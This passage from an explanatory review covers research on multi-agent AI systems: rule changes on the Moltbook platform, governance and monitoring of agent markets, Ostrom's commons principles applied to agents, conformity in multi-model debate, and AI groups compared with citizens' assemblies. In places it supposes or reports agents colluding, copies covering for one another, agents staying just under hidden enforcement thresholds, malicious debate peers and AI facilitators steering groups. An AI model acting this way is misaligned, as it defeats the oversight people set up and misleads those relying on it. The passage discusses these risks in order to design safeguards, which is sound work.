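Zerhoudi and colleagues also compared activity before and after changes to the instructions that Moltbook's agents regularly download:

| Change in February or March 2026 | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| Limits on what new agents can do on their first day | 88% fewer first-day actions per new agent |
| A ban on promoting cryptocurrency in the main community | 83% fewer such posts a day there |
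| New instructions, including not to post "just because it's been a while" | 48% fewer posts a day |

The paper concludes that hard constraints work and soft guidance doesn't. But the second and third changes included plain written instructions, so the results partly suggest that agents follow written rules, at least when these are specific. The ban's effect also didn't last. Cryptocurrency posts later rose to 53.1% of posts in the main community, compared with 40.5% before the ban.

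Even the first result is uncertain. The new limit was three posts, but agents who joined after it took effect averaged 3.57 on their first day, so either the site didn't enforce it strictly or the researchers measured the day differently from the site. Almost all the fall in activity came from comments, and the limits may not have caused it. They took effect on 8 February, one day before the token flood peaked, when many new accounts may have existed only to post tokens and would not have commented anyway.

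### Agents from different organizations

One company can change the rules for everyone on Moltbook, but agents that trade across organizations may not share an authority that can do this. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), sorts deployments by who can enforce a rule.

| Setting | Who can enforce rules | Main difficulty |
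|---|---|---|
| One organization runs every agent | That organization | Agents can act faster than people can review |
| Several organizations accept shared terms | The market's operator, or a body the members create | No member can see the whole system |
| Agents meet on the open internet | Each organization for its own agents, plus voluntary schemes | An agent can return under a new identity |

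In a shared market, some rules have to bind everyone, because a company that makes its agents conserve a shared resource will lose out to companies that don't. Companies can be relied on even less to prevent collusion, since a company usually profits when its own agent colludes. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend that the market's terms require monitoring, and that its operator look for suspicious patterns across all the agents.

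They also argue that threats such as dismissal or legal liability don't deter agents. This seems to conflict with the Cournot results, but those agents were instructed to maximise profit, and their prompts included the fines. A fine that reaches the owner a month later can't influence the agent during the transaction, but it can give the owner a reason to fix or replace the agent.

Sanctions also do little when a breach is an honest mistake. In one of the report's examples, a company authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during a negotiation that lasts several days. The agent checks its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. A final check before the purchase would prevent this, and a cooling-off period would let the company cancel.

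*Virtual Agent Economies* and *Distributional AGI Safety* (both 2025), by Nenad Tomašev and co-authors at Google DeepMind, propose designing whole markets for agents instead of letting them develop unplanned. The proposals combine incentives for good behaviour with lasting cryptographic identities, records that nobody can alter, and smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically. A smart contract could hold a buyer's payment until the seller's code passes agreed tests. It would be less useful for buying advice, because a program can't easily check whether advice is honest.

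The designers could also give each user's agent the same budget to bid for scarce resources. This would keep wealthy users from buying everything, but only if the market could stop one user from entering many agents. Reid and colleagues describe the risk that capable agents will earn more, buy more computing power and become even more capable.

The proposals differ on how much agents should know about enforcement. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues make the graph public so that agents can learn what to avoid and auditors can check every penalty. Reid and colleagues want to keep secret the conditions that trigger emergency limits on a shared resource, because agents who knew them could stay just short of triggering the limits. An operator could publish the rules and penalties but show the exact thresholds only to an outside auditor. The notices in the Cournot experiment came close to this, since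 they listed the kinds of behaviour under review but omitted most of the thresholds.

It also matters who controls the enforcer. The Cournot system uses separate programs to detect violations, choose penalties and carry them out, but one research team wrote and ran them all. A marketplace that writes the rules, looks for violations and suspends sellers has similar power, and it may also sell its own products alongside theirs. Reid and colleagues suggest that members name arbitrators in advance for disputes over valuable deals.

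Dividing these powers among several AI agents may not make the agents independent of one another. In an experiment by Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli, which the Gradient Institute report cites, groups of language models developed shared conventions and strong collective biases without central direction. If copies of one model detect violations, judge them and hear the appeals, a shared bias could affect all three stages. Using different models would help somewhat, and a person could hear the most serious appeals.

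### Ostrom's principles for shared resources

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems that communities had managed for generations without exhausting them. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she identified eight principles that successful communities tended to share. AI agents could benefit from these principles. In simulated fisheries and pastures that Reid and colleagues cite, language models with neutral instructions usually used up the resource quickly, although they could have chosen a sustainable strategy.

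Several of the principles work only if members can't easily copy or replace themselves:

| Principle | Version for agents | Effect of copying or replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | Registered users only | One owner can register many times |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Limits based on the system's capacity | Little |
| Users can help change the rules | Agents vote on amendments | Copies can outvote everyone else |
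| Monitors who are users or answer to them | Agents or programs check a shared log | Copies can cover for one another |
| Penalties that increase with repeated violations | Warnings, then fines, then suspension | A renamed agent always gets the first warning |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | An agreed arbitrator | Little |
| Outside authorities respect the community's right to organise | Law that lets markets set and enforce terms | Little |
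| Several layers of rules for large systems | Rules for each owner, market and country | Little |

Applying the vulnerable principles to owners instead of agents would solve much of this, if an identity system can link agents to their owners. A warning to one of a company's agents would then count against all of them.

Ostrom describes a 1517 rule in the Swiss village of Törbel that allowed villagers to send only as many cows to the shared summer pasture as they could feed over the winter. Using a second name didn't help a villager get around the rule, because the limit depended on how much hay the villager had. A job queue could similarly give each owner a share of the capacity based on a fee or deposit, and divide that share among the owner's agents, so that creating more agents wouldn't get the owner any more capacity.

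Törbel also funded enforcement by letting the official who fined villagers for sending too many cows keep half of each fine. An agent paid the same way would have a reason to monitor the queue closely, but it would also profit from reporting violations that never happened, so someone else should hear appeals.

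## Diversity of participants: AI groups compared with citizens' assemblies

Ostrom's first principle limits who may use a shared resource. A group that discusses a question also needs a rule about who belongs to it, even an unwritten one. If an operator starts five copies of one model, all five members have the same training, and later rules about speaking order or voting can't add a view that none of them holds. Democracies sometimes choose members with great care. A citizens' assembly, for example, uses a lottery to select ordinary people, who study a public question and make recommendations.

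### Why copies settle on one answer

In *Multi-LLM Debate*, Andrew Estornell and Yang Liu (2024) describe mathematically what happens when similar models talk. They assume that a model answers a question by weighing several possible ideas of what lies behind it, and that it treats each message as evidence for one idea or another. For each message, the model multiplies an idea's weight by how probable the message would be if that idea were right.

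Suppose an agent at first considers the right idea four times as likely as a wrong one, and each message supporting the wrong idea doubles that idea's odds. After two such messages, the agent considers both ideas equally likely. After five, it considers the wrong one eight times as likely. If the five messages came from copies with the same misconception, they contain little more information than one message would, but by doubling the odds each time, the agent counts them as five separate pieces of evidence.

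Estornell and Liu prove that as the number of identical agents grows, the chance that another round of debate will change the leading idea approaches zero. They also prove that average accuracy falls as more agents share a misconception. The first result applies to very large groups, but most real debates have three to ten agents. Their remedy, diversity pruning, passes on only the answers that differ most from one another. This keeps a popular mistake from outweighing a rare right answer, but it can't help if no agent gave the right answer.

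Copies can also make the same choice without influencing one another, like the 18 of 30 agents that gave their code branches the same name. In an Anthropic writing workshop, several agents titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. When Anthropic told each agent in another group to build something impressive of its own, over half chose either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile its own code. The agents did not use their shared channel to divide up the work, and those with similar projects ran into similar problems.

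Anthropic is concerned that most copies of an AI model will make the same bad decision at once, whereas in a human crowd only one person might make it. It expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more because they will have different histories and often different developers.

### When a shared bias takes over

A group can end up far more biased than any of its members. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026) explains this with a model physicists use for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with its neighbours.

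Let m be the share of agents choosing the first of two options minus the share choosing the second. It is 0 for an even split and 1 if everyone chooses the first. In the next round, m becomes

tanh((λzm + b) / T),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between −1 and 1. Here λ is how strongly an agent conforms, z is how many others it sees, and b is its own bias. T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is.

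The important quantity is λz/T. If it is well below 1, the group stays close to its members' own bias. If it is above 1, a small bias snowballs. Suppose b/T is 0.05, so that an agent alone picks the first option 52.5% of the time. With λz/T at 0.5, the group settles at 55%. With λz/T at 2, the share rises to 57%, 67%, 81%, 93% and 97% over five rounds, and settles at 98%. (In small groups the change around the threshold is gradual.)

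Okawa tested 11 models on choices with no right answer, such as whether to give a management task to John or Jane. At low temperatures, weak biases grew into near-unanimous preferences, as the theory predicts. At low temperatures, groups of GPT-4.1 Nano agents that picked stocks also concentrated more heavily on US companies and earned worse returns.

But a low temperature amplifies the agent's own bias as well as the influence of its peers, because T divides both in this formula. An agent with a bias of 0.05 and no peers picks its favourite 52.5% of the time at a temperature of 1, and 73% at 0.1. Biased agreement at low temperatures is therefore weak evidence of conformity. Okawa's estimates of λ were negative for the GPT models, which suggests that they tended to move away from their peers, yet GPT-4.1 Nano groups still ended up nearly unanimous.

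In Okawa's experiments, mixing different models in a group weakened the biased consensus but did not remove it. Okawa first tested groups of three copies of GPT-4.1, Llama 405B or DeepSeek, adding an artificial bias of varying strength, and then repeated the test with one agent of each kind. The final value of m ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 in the groups of copies and from −0.5 to 0.2 in the mixed groups.

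### Mixing models to get the right answer

According to *Think More or Read More?* (2026), mixing models raises the accuracy a large group can reach if errors are less correlated between different models than between copies of one model. A model that tends towards the wrong answer can still lower the group's accuracy.

Different models often make the same mistakes, as Kohli's nine judges did. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama decided how bets on real events had turned out. Each model was right about 82% of the time, and their majority vote was right 82.9% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time.

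Tests of mixed groups have produced very different results, partly because they use different baselines. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports that two agents with different models and personas beat 16 identical ones. Other studies compare the mixed group with the best group of copies, which is a harder test:

- In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), mixed teams did worse than the best single-model team in six of eight comparisons. On hard arithmetic problems, a team of Qwen and Llama agents scored 33.7%, while Qwen agents alone scored 58.8%. The same test produced a striking exception, in which Llama and Ministral agents reached 62.0% together but only 39.3% and 20.7% in separate teams.
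- *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found that most mixed groups scored somewhere between the worst and the best group of copies.

Using only the best model will often work better than mixing models, but an operator who doesn't know which one is best can mix them to avoid relying entirely on the worst.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026), the largest test, separates the effect of a team's membership from the effect of its discussion. It used 80 teams, each made up of three different open models, which debated for three rounds. For comparison, each model also answered three times without seeing the others' answers, and the most common of the nine answers was taken as the team's answer. Voting gave the right answer 89.4% of the time and debate 88.4%.

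Discussion worked better in mixed teams than among identical agents. Mixed teams overturned 63.7% of the wrong majorities they started with, compared with 42.9% for identical agents. But voting benefited at least as much from the same variety. In 19 cases, mixed teams of weak or average models beat their own best member by ten points or more after a debate, and the same models gained even more by voting. Team accuracy depended mainly on the members' ability, ranging from 93.7% for three strong models to 75.6% for three weak ones. All of these models are much weaker than the leading ones, so stronger models may gain more from hearing a different view.

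Mixing model families also offers some protection against a malicious agent. In every setting tested in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026), replacing one honest agent with an honest agent from another model family improved the performance of a group that contained a malicious agent.

Giving copies of one model different personas is cheaper than using different models, but it is a poor substitute. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert all ran on one model, and the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.52 to 0.86. The skeptic was more independent on two of the harder sets of questions. Ferreira and colleagues found that three nearly identical personas lowered accuracy by 4.2 to 7.3 points on three tests. The most varied personas did less harm, but average accuracy was still lower than with no personas.

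### Mixing models when there is no right answer

Agreement doesn't show that a group is right about a question of values, such as how much to spend on housing, and an operator may want a group that shows where people's values conflict. In *Preserving Disagreement*, Sela (2026) ran 120 simulated deliberations on housing and child welfare. Seven agents read a debate about three policies and ranked the policies, each from an assigned point of view such as security or simplicity. Their first choices clustered less when each agent used a different small model than when all used the same model. The measure of clustering fell from 70.9% to 46.1% for child welfare and from 46.0% to 22.9% for housing.

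Some of the added variety came from small models playing their roles badly, so more disagreement isn't necessarily better. Three of the seven agents had the same assigned value, security, but still differed, partly because one of them kept drifting into arguments about performance. When Claude Sonnet 4 checked the agents' reasoning, it found faithful reasoning on both sides in only about half of the expected conflicts between values.

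Stronger models may voice disagreement without acting on it. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), pairs and trios of agents discussed 50 questions from international opinion surveys. In pairs prompted to test each other's positions, 43.7% of replies leaned towards disagreement when the agents came from different model families, compared with 12.0% when they were copies of one model. But in every kind of group, more than 92% of agents ended with their initial answer.

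Discussion can also reduce the variety created by mixing models. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) compared debate with voting in creative work by agents from different model families. Debate produced better-rated work, but the results were more alike.

### How an assembly chooses and prepares its members

Organisers of citizens' assemblies usually start by inviting thousands of randomly chosen people. They then select members through a second lottery among those who accept, arranged so that the members match the population in age, sex, region, education and sometimes opinion.

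Suppose half the population has no university degree, but only 250 of 1,000 volunteers have no degree. To fill 100 seats, the organisers draw 50 members from those 250 and 50 from the other 750. A volunteer without a degree then has a one in five chance of a seat, and a volunteer with a degree has a one in 15 chance. This method corrects only for traits the organisers measure. People who volunteer are probably more interested in politics than those who don't, and the second lottery can't fully correct for that.

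The members then receive briefing papers that present several sides of the issue, and they question experts. Facilitators lead small groups, invite quiet members to speak and stop anyone from dominating. Assemblies often meet over several weekends. Ireland's assembly of 2016 to 2018 had 99 citizens and a judge as chair. It spent five weekends on abortion before recommending the change that voters approved in a 2018 referendum.

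A deliberative poll uses similar methods to answer a different question, which is how public opinion would change if people had time to learn and talk. A random sample of people answer a survey, study the issue, discuss it and answer the survey again. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run more than 150 of these polls, according to *A Normative Benchmark for the Influence of Large Language Models on Users' Views* (2026).

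Random selection is meant to be fair and to bring together people who think differently. There is no comparable population of AI agents to draw from. An operator could pick models at random from a list, but many would have learned from the same texts.

### The Deliberative Reason Index

Simon Niemeyer, Francesco Veri and colleagues developed the Deliberative Reason Index to help political scientists who study assemblies tell whether discussion helped when there is no known correct answer. Before and after the discussion, participants rate 20 to 40 statements about the issue, called considerations, and rank a few policies. The index measures whether people who agree about the considerations agree to the same extent about the policies.

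For each pair of participants, the researchers calculate one correlation between their ratings of the considerations and another between their rankings of the policies. The gap is the difference between the two, ignoring its sign. The index is

1 − 2 × (average gap over all pairs).

Here is an example with three people, who form three pairs:

| Pair | Correlation on considerations | Correlation on policies | Gap |
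|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Ana and Cleo | −0.3 | −0.6 | 0.3 |
| Ben and Cleo | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

The average gap is 0.2, so the index is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Cleo disagrees with the other two about what to do, but this lowers the index only a little because she also disagrees with them about the reasons. The index would be lower if Ana and Cleo shared concerns but wanted opposite policies, which would suggest that at least one of them hadn't thought the matter through.

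If all the members of an AI group give identical answers, every correlation is 1 and every gap is 0, so the group gets a perfect score on the index without having reconciled any differences. Researchers therefore also have to measure how much the members differed at the start.

### AI groups on 12 assembly topics

In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) applied these measures to groups of five agents on 12 topics that real assemblies had discussed, including climate policy, health care and the future of a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. Of the 11 model configurations, nine used a single model from the GPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek or Kimi families, with reasoning on in some and off in others. The other two combined agents from different families.

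Each configuration took part in three versions of the experiment:

- The agents answered the survey twice with no discussion in between.
- They discussed the topic for two rounds after a short prompt that told them to deliberate.
- They discussed it for two rounds after a longer prompt that asked them to give reasons, consider the common good, engage with others' arguments and avoid premature consensus.

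Repeating every combination five times gave 1,980 runs, 660 of them without discussion. *Can LLMs deliberate?* reports the same experiments, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

The table shows the main results. The AI groups' figures for index gain and diversity are from the longer prompt. Diversity is the average distance between two members' survey answers.

| Measure | AI groups | People |
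|---|---|---|
| Quality of discussion, from 0 to 4 | 2.94 | 2.98 |
| Gain in the index | 0.029 | 0.099 |
| Diversity before discussion | 6.5 | 18.8 |
| Change in diversity | +0.26 | −1.21 |

An automated scorer rated the quality of the discussions on features such as justification and respect. The AI groups scored about as well as people, but the human score came from Europolis, a European deliberative poll on other topics. The score is also weak evidence of whether anyone learned something. Flechtner describes transcripts in which agents politely elaborated different parts of a position they already shared and rarely defended incompatible positions.

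The index rose less than a third as much as it did for people. With the short prompt, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. The groups improved most on the Fremantle bridge, by about 0.24, and got worse on Swiss health care reform and a ban on begging in Uppsala. Flechtner concludes that discussion among agents helps with practical questions and fails on ethical ones. This may be right, but 12 topics are too few to establish it, and none of the effects on single topics remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

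The human gain is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.026 to 0.196. The AI figure subtracts the change when agents simply retook the survey. The human figure appears to be a before-and-after difference, so some of that gain might have occurred without a discussion.

Mixed groups started with a diversity of about 9.5, higher than that of the groups of copies but only half that of the groups of people. Their diversity showed the same slight increase after discussion.

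Flechtner argues that this increase reverses the human pattern, in which different views come together. The AI change is small, however, and the human pattern isn't universal. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), a study of human deliberations, found that participants' opinions sometimes converged and sometimes diverged, depending on the issue, while opinions in the control groups consistently converged. Convergence is therefore a doubtful sign that deliberation has worked.

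### Giving agents real people's views

The agents' low diversity might be due to the prompts, which contained no instruction to differ. Flechtner tested this in a pilot with three topics, two models and 60 deliberations.

A program sorted the real participants in each assembly into five clusters by how they had rated the considerations. A language model then wrote a description of each cluster's views, without mentioning age, occupation or other personal details. Another model predicted from the description which considerations mattered most to the cluster. If it got too few right, the first model rewrote the description. Each of the five agents received one of the five descriptions.

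Starting diversity rose from about 7.5 to 27.7, well above the human average of 18.8. But the index fell by 0.058, which could easily be chance. The agents came to agree more about the considerations but not about the policies, while people had come to agree more about both, especially the policies. Flechtner suggests that the agents adjusted their reasons to fit their conclusions.

The groups also differed from the assemblies because every cluster got one seat, regardless of its size. On energy policy, the clusters contained 1, 2, 2, 10 and 14 people, so three of the five agents represented views that only five of the 29 participants held. A typical group of five people from that assembly would have been much less divided. The prompt also told agents to adopt their viewpoint "consistently" in both the surveys and the discussion, even though the test was meant to measure whether they changed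 their minds.

### What the AI groups lacked

| Feature | Citizens' assemblies | Flechtner's AI groups |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of members | Lottery matched to the population | Copies of one model, or models from different families |
| Briefing | Papers and experts | The topic, and whatever the model already knew |
| Facilitation | Trained facilitators | None, though every agent spoke once per round |
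| Time | Usually days | Two turns per agent |

The low index gain could come from any of these differences, so it doesn't show that the models can't deliberate. A citizens' assembly that met for ten minutes without briefing papers might not gain much either.

The design also made low diversity likely because Flechtner set the temperature to zero, which removes nearly all randomness from a model's answers. Five copies with the same prompt should then complete the first survey almost identically. The mixed groups' 9.5 better indicates how much variety an operator can get by choosing members, though the temperature setting suppressed some variation within each model there too.

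The second survey showed each agent its own earlier answers before asking it to update them, which may also have reduced the gains. Later research suggests that such reminders make agents much less likely to change their minds.

### Later models and a real deliberative poll

No one seems to have replied directly to Flechtner yet, or repeated the index test with the models of late 2026. The closest follow-up, *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026), tested six models, including GPT-6-sol and Claude Haiku 5.5, against Korean surveys and a real deliberative poll, but it measured opinions rather than the index.

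Researchers gave GPT-6-sol 640 detailed descriptions of Korean citizens, balanced by sex, age, education and region. On eight policy questions, the simulated citizens' answers differed from those of real Koreans by an average of 31 percentage points, compared with 41 points when the model had no description. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1, which makes the model's answers more random, did not change the 31-point gap. On the original questionnaire, two simulated citizens of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair of answers 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real people. Neither newer models nor more randomness stopped the agents from being too alike.

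Groups of six agents then discussed the questions for three rounds, and between 35% and 50% of the agents changed sides. Persuasion may not be the cause, because in five of the six models the groups ended up in nearly the same place on average when each agent wrote its three contributions without seeing anyone else's. A one-line reminder of each agent's starting position greatly reduced the switching. This may explain why so few agents changed their answers in Qian's experiment, where the initial answers stayed in the prompt.

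The last test used a 2017 poll on whether South Korea should resume building two nuclear reactors. For each model, Jang and colleagues created 498 agents from the survey records of real respondents, whom they chose to match the panel's initial opinions, sex and age. This is close to random selection for agents. The agents also read short summaries of both sides' arguments. The table shows what share of those who chose a side wanted to resume construction, for the real panel and two of the models.

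| | Before information | After information | After discussion | After writing alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% | – |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% | 48.6% |

The real panel's views hardly changed during three days of discussion, and it recommended resuming construction. With each of the six models, most agents ended up in favor of halting it. The models correctly stated the real outcome when asked directly, and hiding the plant's name brought none of their results more than two points closer to the panel's.

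The agents also gave little weight to their peers' arguments. When the researchers presented the same opposing argument with different labels, fewer agents changed sides if it was attributed to another participant than if it had no source. When it was attributed to the agent itself, between 81% and 93% changed sides. Discussion can't help a group much if its members respond to arguments this way.

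This study answers some of the objections to Flechtner's. It used newer models, a temperature of 1 during discussion, members based on real people and a short briefing, and the agents still didn't behave like the public. But reasoning was switched off, and each agent had only five facts about its respondent, plus that person's first answer in some runs. Three rounds of text are also much less discussion than a three-day meeting, and there were no experts to question and no moderators.

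Adding an AI moderator might not close the gap. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) studied groups of people with AI facilitators and found that participants preferred the facilitators that seemed inclusive, though participation did not become more equal. The facilitators also steered the groups' conclusions, and participants reported more trust in the process in the same conditions. A human facilitator can steer a group too, but an assembly can question or replace one person more easily than it can detect a slant shared by every group that uses the same model.

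Flechtner, like Jang and colleagues, sees a more modest role for AI in public deliberation, in which agents can summarise evidence, translate, and collect arguments for people to consider. In the Korean experiments, agents nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons they gave over the course of a discussion, and most gave reasons for both sides. Jang and colleagues had no benchmark for whether these reasons covered the ones real citizens care about, so an assembly using a list of them would still need to ask its members what was missing.
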